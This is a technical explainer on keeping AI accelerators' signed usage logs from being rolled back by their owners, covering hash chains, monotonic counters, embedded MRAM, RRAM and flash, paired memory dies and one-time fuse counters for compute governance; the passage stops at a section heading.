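# Protecting AI accelerator logs from rollback without on-chip flash memory

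## How an old copy of a log can pass as the current one

AI accelerators are the processors, mostly graphics chips built for data centres, on which companies train and run large AI models. The largest training runs can occupy more than 100,000 of these chips at once. Several proposals for regulating AI would therefore measure how much computation the chips have done and compare the total with what the company declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on self-reported figures. An accelerator that kept its own usage log, signed with a key the chip's owner cannot read, would give better evidence to a verifier, meaning an outside party such as a regulator, an auditor or the other side of a treaty.

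The log has to survive power cuts, but a chip's working memory is erased when the power goes, and the most advanced manufacturing processes for logic chips offer no standard rewritable memory that keeps its content without power. The log is therefore stored on a disk or flash chip elsewhere in the server, which belongs to the owner whose conduct the log records. The owner cannot forge entries without the signing key, but can keep an old copy of the log and put it back later. Replacing a device's current saved state with an older copy that still carries a valid signature is called a rollback. It destroys freshness, the property that a saved state is the latest one. The signature doesn't reveal the rollback, because it shows only who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, not whether a later record exists.

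### Entries, hashes and a signature

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip can measure its own activity and sign the results. Meters on the chip count clock cycles or some other indicator of activity. Before any measuring begins, the chip generates a pair of keys and releases the public one. It keeps the private key inside and uses it to sign the measurements. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that a measurement came from that chip.

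A signed figure is enough for a single reading. A history needs its entries tied together, and the usual tool for that is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function H turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, and for a sound function nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. For each new entry eₙ the chip computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

where ‖ means that the previous hash and the new entry go in one after the other. The chip then signs the pair (n, hₙ). This signed pair is a checkpoint: a short summary, fixed at one moment, that commits the chip to every entry up to number n.

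Suppose the chip writes one entry a day. Entry 1 records 20 hours of use on Monday, entry 2 records 4 hours on Tuesday, and entry 3 records 24 hours on Wednesday, when the owner did an undeclared training run. After Wednesday, the storage holds three entries and a signature over (3, h₃). The owner cannot change Wednesday's entry to 2 hours, because h₃ would change and the signature would no longer match. The owner also cannot remove Tuesday's entry and keep Wednesday's, because h₃ was computed from h₂.

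But on Tuesday night the same storage held entries 1 and 2 and a signature over (2, h₂), and the owner kept a copy. After the owner restores that copy, the chip restarts, recomputes h₁ and h₂ from the entries, and checks its own signature. The check passes because the chip did produce that signature on Tuesday. The next entry attaches to h₂ and takes position 3, so the log has no gap and no record of the undeclared run.

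Dates in the entries would not expose this, because the log would show no activity on Wednesday, just as it would if the machine had been switched off that day. A running number in each entry would not help either, because restoring the old copy also restores the old number. An auditor with the site's electricity records might well find the idle Wednesday odd, but those records are coarse evidence from outside the chip. As Ansari points out, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing.

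### The two-run argument

An old copy of a log can pass as the current one even if the log format is well designed. To see why, let F be everything in the chip that never changes after manufacture, such as its key and boot code, and let S be everything else that survives a power cut. When power returns, working memory is blank, so the chip's behaviour depends only on F, S and whatever reaches the chip from outside after the restart.

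In an honest run, the chip reaches state S₂, loses power, and restarts with S₂. In a rollback run, the chip continues from S₂ to S₃ before losing power, and the owner writes S₂ back before the chip restarts. F and S are identical in the two runs at the moment of restart, so any test in the boot process must give the same result in both. A chip that accepts S₂ after an innocent power cut will therefore also accept it after a rollback. Designers can't solve this by making the chip reject S₂, because no customer would buy a chip that fails to restart after an innocent power cut.

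Random numbers do not help distinguish the two runs. Numbers drawn after the restart have the same distribution in both, so the chance of rejection is also the same. Encryption and stronger signatures do not help either, because they change only what S contains.

Every workable design makes one of the argument's premises false. The first premise is that the owner can restore all of S. A designer can prevent this by keeping part of S in memory on the die, in one-time fuses, in a storage device that authenticates its writes, or in a separate security chip. The second is that the chip goes through a blank restart, which a designer can avoid by keeping some of its memory powered from a battery. The third is that nothing reaching the chip after the restart differs between the runs. A designer can change this by having other machines, or the verifier, record the later state and send it to the chip.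 That message has to be authentic and tied to this particular restart, or the owner could answer with an old one. A verifier who already holds checkpoint 3 can also detect the rollback without the chip, by noticing that its log now ends at checkpoint 2.

*Memoir*, a 2011 system by Parno, Lorch and colleagues for protecting small pieces of sensitive software, addresses the same problem. It assumes an adversary who fully controls the machine's bulk storage and electricity, and can therefore retrieve old versions of any stored data and force a restart at any moment. It also assumes that the protected software has a small amount of trusted persistent storage. The two-run argument explains why *Memoir* needs that storage, because without it or outside help, no system could protect against rollback by a local adversary this strong.

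### Other ways to mislead a verifier

Some neighbouring forms of cheating resemble log rollback but need different cures.

In a firmware rollback, the owner loads an older version of the chip's program rather than an older copy of its log. The manufacturer signed that version in good faith, but it may contain a known vulnerability or predate logging altogether. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) relies on a common defence, in which the chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept and can only raise that number. The number needs to change only when the manufacturer wants to retire an old release, whereas a log changes with every entry, so a chip can have sound protection against old firmware and none for its log. It needs both, since a log is of little use if the owner can load firmware that does not write one.

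An owner can also keep two copies of the log that are identical through entry 2 but differ at entry 3, and show each to a different audience. If the audiences compare copies, they will see that the same chip signed two different hashes for the same position, which proves misconduct. A plain rollback leaves that kind of proof only if an outside party kept the discarded checkpoint.

An owner can also withhold logs, which requires no old copy. For example, an owner with 1,000 accelerators could hand over complete, current logs from 900 of them and not mention the rest. O'Gara and colleagues point out that developers using training clusters can report selectively unless the regulator can establish which devices took part. Memory inside the chip doesn't help with this, but an inventory of chips does, as does a deadline after which a missing report counts as a violation.

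### Counters, and the crash that locks out an honest device

The classic remedy for log rollback is a monotonic counter, a stored number that can go up but never down, even if the chip loses power. The chip raises the counter each time it saves a new state and writes the counter's value into that state. At boot, it compares the counter with the value in the stored state. If the counter is 8 and the stored value is 7, the state is stale and the chip rejects it.

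Parno and colleagues show how this simple counter scheme fails. They require state continuity, meaning that a device can always resume after an interruption and does so from its last state. They split this into safety, which means that no adversary can put the device into a state it should not be in, including an earlier one, and liveness, which means that no crash can leave the device unable to continue. The scheme as described has safety but lacks liveness. Suppose the chip raises the counter from 7 to 8 and the power fails before the matching state reaches the disk. State 8 existed only in working memory, so it is lost. The latest surviving copy is numbered 7 and the counter cannot return to 7, so the chip can never start again, even though its owner did nothing wrong.

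If the chip instead saves state 8 before raising the counter, a crash between the two steps leaves state 8 in storage while the counter still reads 7. A chip that requires an exact match will then accept state 7 and lose the last entry. A chip that also accepts a state one step ahead lets the owner choose between states 7 and 8. Since the owner controls the power, they can cause such a crash deliberately and discard the latest entry under either rule. Memoir prevents this by keeping a summary of past inputs in trusted storage, so that a device recovering from a crash can only repeat the step it had already begun.

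A device that nobody has tampered with can still lock itself out if it loses power after raising the counter but before completing the save. Assume, for illustration, 100,000 accelerators, one unplanned power cut per chip per year, and a tenth of a second between the two steps. About three chips a year would lock themselves out with hourly saves, and about 170 with saves every minute. These are small fractions, but each lockout leaves an accelerator unusable, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms become an operational problem across thousands of chips. A repair service could restore these devices, but anyone who can make a locked-out chip accept state 7 again can perform a rollback, so the reset procedure needs at least as much protection as the counter.

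Usage logs have one advantage over most software here, because a designer can resolve uncertainty about usage against the owner. O'Gara and colleagues mention a counter that the chip raises by a set amount at every boot. If that amount equals the most usage that a crash could have erased, the owner gains nothing by cutting the power. The counter slightly overstates an honest owner's usage after each crash, but the machine keeps working. This method accounts for lost usage in the total but does not recover the missing entries, so a verifier still can't learn from the log what the chip was doing in the lost interval.

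### The owner as adversary

Most chip security protects the owner from someone else, such as a thief, a malicious program, or another customer on the same server. O'Gara and colleagues stress that in monitoring AI chips, the attacker may be the user who physically possesses the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism on a chip, including a company that wants to evade a rule. The report adds that commercial security features are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand.

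CNAS distinguishes three contexts, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt the same division. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large sums and do not care if they are discovered.

When the log sits in ordinary storage, rolling it back requires no microscope and no damage to the chip. System administrators also restore backups for legitimate reasons, so an owner whom the verifier catches can plausibly call the rollback an accident. A designer should therefore expect rollback even in the minimally adversarial context, where elaborate hardware attacks are unlikely.

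The tiers also affect whether a design must prevent rollback or only expose it later. An owner who fears discovery will probably not roll back the log if the next audit is certain to reveal it. An owner who does not care about discovery will do it anyway, so detection matters only if it has consequences, such as a regulator refusing to renew the chip's licence. Ansari, who sorts adversaries into commercial actors, non-state groups and nation states, argues that governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, on the model of International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, rather than wait for unbreakable hardware. For usage logs, this looks right in the covert tier. Evidence of tampering helps less in the open tier, where the attacker would also use laboratory equipment to attack the counter itself.

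### What governance proposals ask the chip to store

O'Gara and colleagues treat persistent storage as a basic component of hardware governance. They would use a monotonic counter for any quantity that only grows and must survive a restart, such as the total number of arithmetic operations a chip has performed. They suggest holding the value in flash memory, but flash is slow to write and wears out, so the chip cannot save a fast-moving count at every step. It could instead keep the count in working memory and use a capacitor, which stores a small amount of charge, to copy the value to flash as the power fails. As a compromise, it could save at regular intervals, such as every hour, and use the capacitor to save whatever has accumulated since the last save. They warn designers to expect an owner who times the power loss to spoil the write. For values that change rarely, they suggest burning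 one fuse per step.

Besides counters, they want secure memory for keys, licences and possibly a record of the kind of computation a chip has performed. Ideally, only one trusted component could read or write this memory. They say standard configuration storage in a modern chip comes close, but governance would require more frequent rewriting and stricter security. They mention ordinary flash inside a protective enclosure with a filtered power supply as one option, but leave open where the flash would sit. If it sits outside the processor die, its security depends entirely on the enclosure and the link between the flash and the die.

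Even a chip that stores very little state can run into the rollback problem, as Petrie's proposal for offline licensing shows. Under this scheme, an AI chip works only while it has an unused licence. The regulator signs each licence, a small file that specifies one chip, a number of clock cycles and a licence ID. The chip accepts an ID only if it is higher than any used before. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or just under eight days of work at an assumed clock rate of 1.5 gigahertz.

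The chip must keep a record of which licence IDs it has used, or the owner could reuse one licence indefinitely. Petrie considers having the chip sign that record, but a signature stops only simple edits. The owner can still reload an earlier signed version, in which the used licence is unused again. Parno and colleagues distinguish replay, where someone sends an old message to a recipient whose state has moved on and who can therefore reject it, from rollback, where the recipient's own state returns to an earlier version. Licence IDs prevent replay only while nobody can roll back the record of used IDs. Petrie prefers to store that record in spare fuse bits. If a chip has no secure memory, he would have it request permission from the regulator at each boot.

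When a chip loses power, it loses whatever remains of its current licence. The design accepts this because keeping the balance would require rewritable memory that is safe from outside writes, and Petrie does not assume that the chip has any. As with the counter that rounds up, this leaves the owner worse off. A usage log cannot rely entirely on this approach, because its purpose is to keep a record of past use.

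Rollback protection secures a meter's readings whether or not they are correct, so a log also needs a trustworthy meter. Ansari says on-chip metering still requires research and development, and considers today's performance counters weak against an adversary because their makers built them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware.

### Where US law stands

No US statute in force as of early December 2026 requires any of this, and the bill closest to passage is about chip location. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, would have the Commerce Department implement location verification for advanced AI chips, require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, and commission a study of further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Standard's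 *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* also describes requirements to track location and notify the government, and neither article mentions usage logs.

The annual defence bill is the most likely vehicle. The Senate's version already contained the Chip Security Act in November, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Lawmakers were circulating revised language by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and location trackers were still among the measures under consideration on 3 December (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

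A location mandate would not by itself push chipmakers to solve the rollback problem. In the basic scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server in a known place sends the chip a new challenge and times the signed reply. Because each challenge is new, an old reply cannot pass as a current one, so the chip needs a protected key but no memory of earlier checks.

### A reference accelerator

Designs differ in how often they can store a new value, so they need to be compared on the same workload. The workload used here is an accelerator that runs without a break for five years of 365 days, or 43,800 hours. O'Gara and colleagues assume a current lifetime of about three years, but five is more demanding and allows for chips that pass to a second owner. If the protected storage records every checkpoint and nothing in between, the checkpoint interval sets the loss window, which is the longest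 stretch of recent log that a rollback could remove without detection.

| Checkpoint interval | Loss window | Checkpoints in five years | Checkpoints in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | up to a day | 1,825 | 1,095 |
| One hour | up to an hour | 43,800 | 26,280 |
| One minute | up to a minute | 2,628,000 | 1,576,800 |

The loss window recurs at each restart over the five years. With hourly checkpoints, an owner who could erase 59 minutes once could do so again after the next restart, and the log could then miss most of what the chip did unless the chip counts the missing time against the owner at boot. An outside party collecting checkpoints from 100,000 reference accelerators would receive about 28 a second at hourly intervals and about 1,670 a second at one-minute intervals.

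## Rewritable memory on the die or in the package

The most direct way to stop rollback is to give the accelerator a small rewritable memory on its own die and keep the latest checkpoint there. At each save, the chip writes the log's position and hash into this memory. At boot, it accepts a stored log only if the log contains that checkpoint. An older copy lacks the latest hash, so the chip rejects it.

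This design depends less on anything outside the chip than any other. The chip needs no network connection, other machine or second chip, and there is no cable for the owner to tap. *IEDM: Embedded Memories* (McLellan, 2019) lists a related advantage of flash memory on the die, that nobody can read its contents directly from outside the chip.

Embedded nonvolatile memory is rewritable memory on the logic die that keeps its content without power. Microcontrollers, the small chips that run car engines and household appliances, have had it for decades. Microprocessors made on the most advanced processes lack it, according to TechInsights' *Renesas, TSMC Embed Fast MRAM*.

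### How flash stores a bit, and why it stopped near 28 nanometres

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that can hold electric charge. In the common version, this layer is a floating gate, a piece of conductor with insulation on every side. To write a bit, the chip applies a high voltage that drives electrons into the floating gate through the tunnel oxide, the thin insulation beneath it. The electrons stay there when the power is off, and the chip reads the bit by checking whether their charge has changed the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Repeated writing and erasing wears out the oxide, as *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) explains, so each cell can be written only a limited number of times. Charge-trap cells hold the electrons in a layer of silicon nitride instead.

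Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. Embedded flash reached 28 nm, and 22 nm in some products, then stalled for several reasons.

Writing to flash takes about 10 volts, while advanced logic transistors run on less than one. The chip therefore needs circuits that raise the voltage and sturdier transistors that can withstand it. These add layers to the chip, and each layer requires photomasks, the stencils a factory uses to print patterns on silicon. Sam Geha of the chipmaker Cypress said around 2018 in Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits* that flash adds 8 to 13 masks at 40 nm and 9 to 18 at 28 nm. The count depends on the type of memory cell, and Cypress's slides for the Flash Memory Summit (2017) list only five extra masks for one type of charge-trap flash.

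Around the same generation, chipmakers also replaced the silicon gates of logic transistors with metal ones, which are harder to combine with flash. McLellan, reporting on a course by an engineer from TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, describes combining the two as a serious challenge. But TechInsights' *Renesas R7F702301BEBBA-C TSMC 28nm eFlash Memory Floorplan Analysis* found embedded flash and metal-gate transistors on the same commercial die.

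The next change, from flat transistors to FinFETs, was more disruptive. Most manufacturers made it below about 22 nm. In a FinFET, the current flows through a raised fin with the gate wrapped around it. The memory analyst Tom Coughlin says in EEJournal's *Want to know the future of new memories (MRAM, FRAM, PCM)?* that FinFET processes have no cell for NOR flash, the type that microcontrollers use. A manufacturer could put flat flash cells beside FinFET logic, but the whole chip would then go through the expensive FinFET process. Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, did build a working FinFET flash array at 16/14 nm and presented it in 2016 and 2017. By 2024 it was showing an experimental microcontroller with magnetic memory instead.

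Sources disagree about whether the limit on embedded flash at 28/22 nm is physical. Yole Group, in *With early adopters such as STMicroelectronics and NXP, emerging NVMs reaffirm their potential*, reports an industry consensus that the limit is cost, not scalability. LaPedus, in *5 Takeaways From TSMC's Technology Symposium*, says NOR flash is nearing its physical limits there. Both views have merit. A smaller floating gate holds fewer electrons, and *Experimental Investigation of Programmed State Stability in OxRAM Resistive Memories* (2018) calls this a major bottleneck because losing even a few electrons can change the bit. This physical limit restricts how small a cell can be, but a checkpoint store needs so few cells that they could be large. The remaining physical difficulty is the high writing voltage, which the Renesas array suggests engineers could overcome at added cost.

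Chipmakers have had little reason to put flash on accelerators. *11 Myths About Floating-Poly Embedded Flash* says that graphics and high-performance processors at 14 nm do not need flash on the chip, even though its author, Tiwari, worked for a flash supplier and had an incentive to find demand.

### Magnetic, resistive and phase-change memory

Manufacturers can build three newer kinds of memory in the wiring layers above the transistors, so the kind of transistor underneath matters much less.

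Magnetoresistive memory (MRAM) stores each bit in a cell with two magnetic layers separated by an insulator. One layer's magnetic direction is fixed, and a current through the cell can flip the other's. The cell's resistance depends on whether the two directions match, so the chip reads the bit by measuring resistance. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (2024) gives an endurance above 10¹⁵ writes for individual devices. Manufacturers promise far less for whole products, where every cell must work for years across a range of temperatures. GlobalFoundries (2026) quotes up to 500,000 writes for its automotive MRAM. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC says its 16 nm MRAM passed automotive qualification with less than one chip failure per million after a million cycles.

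GlobalFoundries has qualified its MRAM for operation up to 150 °C. Heat used to be the main objection to MRAM, and Geha had said earlier, in the Semiconductor Engineering article, that it would never work at high temperatures. Magnetic fields remain a concern. *Impact of external magnetic fields on STT-MRAM* (2024) lists studies in which engineers tested magnetic shielding and cells that better resist magnetic fields.

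Car designers worry about stray magnetic fields, but an accelerator's owner might apply a strong one on purpose. This would probably scramble the checkpoint rather than restore an earlier one, because the field carries no information about what the cells used to hold. The same is true of overheating. The owner could still get a complete rollback if the firmware treats unreadable memory as new and restarts the log from zero. The firmware should instead refuse to start the chip, or at least record the failure permanently.

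Resistive memory (RRAM) has a thin insulating film between two electrodes. One voltage pulse creates a narrow conducting path through the film, and another breaks the path. TSMC had 40, 28 and 22 nm versions in volume production by 2024, and the 22 nm version passed a test of 100,000 writes. TSMC's 12 nm version qualified for consumer products in 2025. Yole Group reports that Infineon chose RRAM for a 28 nm automotive microcontroller, although Geha thought it was suitable only for consumer goods. Magnetic fields are not a concern because the cell does not store data magnetically.

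Phase-change memory uses a material that can solidify in two forms. A short, hot pulse of current melts a spot, which cools into a disordered state with high resistance. A gentler pulse lets the atoms settle into a crystal with low resistance. Magnets do not affect the memory, but heat is a concern because heat is also what writes the data. STMicroelectronics has nevertheless put it into automotive microcontrollers. Nenni (2025), in *Memory Matters*, describes the company as the only manufacturer fully committed to phase-change memory, with an 18 nm version on the way.

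| Memory | Smallest node in or near production, 2026 | Smaller nodes under development | Endurance (writes) | Heat and magnetic fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 28/22 nm | 16/14 nm shown in research | 100,000 to 500,000 | automotive versions; magnets no concern |
| MRAM | 16 nm | 12, 8 and 5 nm | 500,000 to 1 million | up to 150 °C; needs protection from strong fields |
| RRAM | 12 nm | 7 and 6 nm | 100,000 at 22 nm | consumer grade at 12 nm, automotive at 28 nm; magnets no concern |
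| Phase-change | 28 nm | 18 nm | 10⁵ to 10⁸ for single devices | automotive versions; magnets no concern |

### Cells made from ordinary transistors

A designer can also make a rewritable cell without special materials. Logic processes already include larger transistors for input and output (I/O), which handle higher voltages than the rest of the chip. The designer connects the gates of several of these transistors and leaves the connection isolated to form a floating gate that works much like the one in flash. Suppliers often sell these cells as multiple-time-programmable memory.

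*A 28 nm AI microcontroller with tightly coupled zero-standby power weight memory* (2025) describes a chip with four megabits of rewritable memory, thousands of times more than a checkpoint requires. Its voltage generator raises the 2.5-volt I/O supply to about 10 volts in six stages, so that no transistor withstands more than its normal voltage. The generator needs no additional high-voltage process steps.

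This approach may not work at 4 or 3 nm, because newer processes generally offer I/O transistors with lower voltage ratings and thinner insulation, through which stored charge leaks faster. Leakage matters less for a usage log than for data in most products, though. McLellan says a replacement for flash must retain data for ten years, because a car's program may sit unchanged for that long. An accelerator rewrites its checkpoint every hour and could refresh it at every boot, so the memory only has to retain data for the longest period without power. An owner could leave the chip unpowered until the charge leaked away, which is another reason to treat a blank memory as a fault.

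This option most deserves a test chip. If a cell could hold its charge for even two or three years on a current accelerator process, the designer could provide on-die rollback protection with some extra silicon area and a voltage generator.

### The gap to current accelerators

*Chip manufacturing*, heise online's report on TSMC's 2025 results, says Nvidia was still using N4, an improved version of TSMC's 5 nm process, for AI accelerators. TSMC's annual report says 3 nm and 2 nm processes "drove flagship smartphone SoCs and the newest AI accelerators" that year. TSMC had qualified MRAM only down to 16 nm and RRAM only down to 12 nm.

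The gap is narrowing for older processes. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) reports that most commercial MRAM and RRAM products use processes of around 20 nm, and that TSMC and the chipmaker NXP have recently introduced 16 nm automotive MRAM chips. Samsung (2023) planned 14 nm MRAM by 2024, 8 nm by 2026 and 5 nm by 2027. In May 2026, the chip design company SEMIFIVE (2026) announced that it had finished designing an AI accelerator with MRAM on Samsung's 8 nm process and had sent the design for manufacture. That chip is for robots and personal computers, not data centres, but it shows that an AI chip designer will accept MRAM on the die for its own reasons. A month later, Samsung had reportedly secured the key technology for a 5 nm-class MRAM cell (Wang, 2026, *Samsung reportedly moves closer to 5nm-class MRAM as TSMC advances its roadmap*).

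A working cell is several years from a qualified process, and carmakers, the main customers, do not need 2 nm. TSMC is also developing 5 nm MRAM, but LaPedus reports that TSMC's next logic process after the 2 nm family, A14, is due in 2028. Unless a large customer asks for something different, on-die MRAM will probably reach the 5 nm generation after the leading accelerators have moved to newer processes.

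### How many writes the log needs

Endurance is a much smaller obstacle than process availability. The reference accelerator's 43,800 hourly checkpoints fit within the 100,000 writes that TSMC tested for 22 nm RRAM. Writing its 2,628,000 one-minute checkpoints to a single cell would exceed every product rating above.

The chip can spread those writes over several slots. If each slot survives E writes and the log needs N checkpoints, the chip needs at least N/E slots, rounded up. It always needs at least two, because a power cut can corrupt the slot it is writing. The chip fills the slots in turn and, at boot, uses the valid slot with the highest recorded position. The table assumes 48 bytes per slot: 32 for the hash, 8 for the position and 8 for a code that detects damage.

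| Writes each slot survives | Slots at hourly intervals | Slots at one-minute intervals | Memory at one-minute intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a pessimistic assumption) | 44 | 2,628 | 126,144 bytes |
| 100,000 | 2 | 27 | 1,296 bytes |
| 500,000 | 2 | 6 | 288 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 3 | 144 bytes |

Even memory cells with very low write endurance would be enough for hourly checkpoints, which would need 44 slots, or about two kilobytes. With MRAM that survives a million writes, the chip could save a checkpoint every second for five years using 158 slots, or less than eight kilobytes. The loss window would then be about a second. These slot counts are minimums, and a cautious designer would at least double them.

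Rewritable memory also makes it easier to avoid the lockout that a simple counter can cause. The chip saves the log to disk, then updates the protected checkpoint. If the power fails between these steps, the chip can accept a log that runs one entry past the checkpoint, because the hash chain still passes through the protected value. A well-timed power cut can therefore erase at most the entries added since the last protected checkpoint.

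### A second die in the same package

Large accelerators already consist of several dies in one package. TSMC's CoWoS packaging places processors beside stacks of working memory, and its CoWoS-L version can also embed other small chips. A designer could therefore add a small 28, 22 or 16 nm die with flash, RRAM or MRAM and leave the main die unchanged. The car industry has considered the same solution. In the Semiconductor Engineering article, Tiwari suggested that a 16/14 nm microcontroller might use a separate 28 nm flash die because that could get it to market sooner.

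The extra die has to tolerate heat from the dies around it. Geha estimated that the inside of a package runs about 15 °C hotter than its surroundings, so a chip rated for 125 °C needs a memory die rated for roughly 150 °C. The automotive memories reach or come close to that rating. Adding the die also means buying, testing and assembling another part. That would be a significant burden for a cheap microcontroller, but it is a small one for a product that already combines processors and memory from different companies.

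The main drawback is that an attacker may be able to reach the link between the two dies. If the second die is plain memory that returns whatever it holds, an owner who opens the package could put a device on the link that answers each request with an old checkpoint. They could also copy the memory's contents, let the chip run, and write the copy back. Either attack would roll back the log, and the package would be the only protection against it.

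To prevent this, the memory die needs some logic and a secret key that it shares with the main die. The factory would pair the two dies once and make the pairing permanent. At boot, the main die sends a new random number, and the memory die returns the checkpoint with an authentication code computed from the key, the checkpoint and that number. The main die can then reject a recorded reply, which was computed from a different number, or a reply from a substitute die, which lacks the key. Each write should also carry a code that depends on the current state, so that nobody can replay an old write, and the main die should wait for an authenticated confirmation before it treats a checkpoint as saved.

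An owner could still cut the link, but then the chip would have no valid checkpoint and should refuse to run. They could also try to extract the key from either die, but that takes laboratory work and risks destroying an expensive part, so it is a threat mainly in the openly adversarial context. A memory die with these functions is effectively a small security chip like those elsewhere on a circuit board, except that opening the accelerator's package is harder than reaching a trace on the board.

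### Who would pay for a few hundred bytes

A chip designer could fairly object that no company will change a leading-edge process to store a few hundred bytes. The extra masks apply to the whole wafer, even if the memory covers very little of it. According to Design & Reuse, adding flash costs 20 to 25 percent of the wafer price in processes for power-management chips. The percentage would be different for an accelerator, but the buyer would get no more computing power for the extra money. New materials can also reduce the share of working chips. Semiconductor Engineering reports that residue from etching MRAM can spread over the wafer and cause short circuits, which would be costly on a very large die.

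This is a convincing argument against adding flash, MRAM or RRAM to a 3 nm process only for usage logs, but it is weaker if the memory has other uses. *TSMC shows its eMRAM technology roadmap* (Mertens, 2021) reports that TSMC has presented embedded MRAM as a possible replacement for the fuses and small memories that hold a chip's configuration. TSMC's annual report also describes research on a faster type of MRAM for AI and high-performance computing. Designers have a commercial reason to want denser on-chip memory, because the conventional kind (SRAM) shrinks more slowly than logic. If one of these projects succeeds, a usage log would need only a small part of a memory that the chip already had. But none of them has a date for a data-centre accelerator, so a regulator can't base plans on them.

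The objection barely applies to cells made from ordinary transistors, which need no new process steps, or to the second die, which leaves the main die's manufacturing process unchanged. A government that wanted rollback protection soon would do better to require a result, such as a checkpoint that survives a power cut and that the owner cannot rewrite, than to require memory on the main die. For accelerators whose design starts in 2026, the paired memory die is the version of this remedy that manufacturers could build with existing processes.

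## Counters made of one-time fuses

Every leading-edge process already offers one kind of on-die memory that keeps its content without power, called one-time-programmable bits. Chipmakers need these bits to store serial numbers, keys and a list of faulty memory rows to bypass. A chip writes a bit by breaking a connection in an eFuse or forming one in an antifuse. Engineers often call both types "fuses" and call writing them "burning".

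Fuses suit rollback protection because no command can restore a burned one. If a chip burns a fuse for each new checkpoint and counts the burned fuses at boot, an owner who takes over all of its software still cannot lower the count. Undoing a burn requires physical work on the die, for example with a focused ion beam, which can add or remove material on a finished chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that these tools are getting cheaper, but an attacker would have to modify each chip separately. Fuses also avoid the second die and exposed link that a separate memory needs, but the chip eventually runs out of them.

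### How a chip burns and reads a fuse

An eFuse is a narrow strip of metal or, on older processes, silicon with a metallic coating. A transistor burns the fuse by driving a current of several milliamperes or more through the strip for a few microseconds. The current drags atoms along the strip, an effect called electromigration, until the resistance rises from roughly a hundred ohms to thousands or more. The chip reads the fuse by passing a much smaller current through it and comparing its resistance with a reference.

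An antifuse starts as an insulator, usually the thin oxide under a transistor's gate. To program the bit, the chip applies several times the normal voltage until the oxide breaks down and leaves a permanent conducting path. To read it, the chip applies a low voltage and checks for a measurable current, since intact oxide passes almost none.

An eFuse burns at a modest voltage, often the roughly 1.8 volts that input and output circuits already use, but the transistor beside it must be wide enough to carry the burning current. Compact eFuse cells take up about one square micrometre, and older ones take up ten or more. An antifuse needs little current, so its cell can be smaller, but it typically needs around 4 to 6 volts, which the chip has to generate with a voltage-raising circuit.

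Either kind can fail. A weak burn may leave a fuse that reads as burned at one temperature and unburned at another. The factory cannot fully test for this, because the only conclusive test of a fuse is to burn it. Foundries generally share their error rates only with customers, but according to CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, one-time bits are far more likely to stick at 0 than to flip to 1 on their own.

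### Why n fuses allow at most n increments

A counter with n fuses allows at most n increments. Each increment must change the pattern of burned and unburned fuses, or the chip could not distinguish the new value from the old one. A burned fuse cannot be restored, so each increment must burn at least one more fuse.

An ordinary binary counter can reach 255 with eight bits because it can clear bits as well as set them. Going from 1 to 2, for example, changes 01 to 10. Fuses cannot be cleared, and a cleverer code would not help, because the argument holds for any assignment of numbers to patterns. Codes for write-once memory let each write carry more information, but they don't allow more than n writes. One of them stores a two-bit value in three fuses and can later replace it with any other two-bit value, which makes two writes from three fuses.

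The simplest code burns one fuse per increment, and the counter's value is the number of burned fuses. This method, which O'Gara and colleagues call unary counting, reaches the limit exactly.

### The cost of reliable reading

If a burned fuse later reads as unburned, the counter drops by one. A chip that requires the log's number to match the counter exactly will then reject the newest log and accept the previous one. This locks out an honest owner and lets a dishonest one roll back the log.

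Designers guard against faulty fuses by using several for each step of the counter. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, recommends three per step for Caliptra, its root of trust. A root of trust is a small block that checks a chip's firmware before the chip runs it. Caliptra treats a step as complete if any of its three fuses reads as burned. This rule is better than a majority vote when bits mostly fail by sticking at 0, the unburned value.

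As an illustration, if one burned fuse in 10,000 reads as unburned and failures are independent, about 2.5 percent of chips with 256 burned single fuses would misread at least one. If the chip instead groups 255 of the fuses into sets of three and takes a majority vote within each set, about one chip in 390,000 would misread a set. Under Caliptra's rule, about one in 12 billion would. Grouping the fuses this way cuts the number of increments by two-thirds, from 256 to 85.

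An error-correcting code normally needs less redundancy, but it does not suit a counter. Its check bits depend on the whole stored word, so some of them may have to change from 1 back to 0 when the counter goes up. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* therefore rules out such codes for counters and warns that the integrity check will most likely fail after two burned bits. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, avoids the problem by using a series of words prepared in advance. The chip can burn each word over the previous one and the check bits stay consistent, according to OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces*. The series can be short because OpenTitan's counter stops at 24.

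### What 256 spare fuses buy

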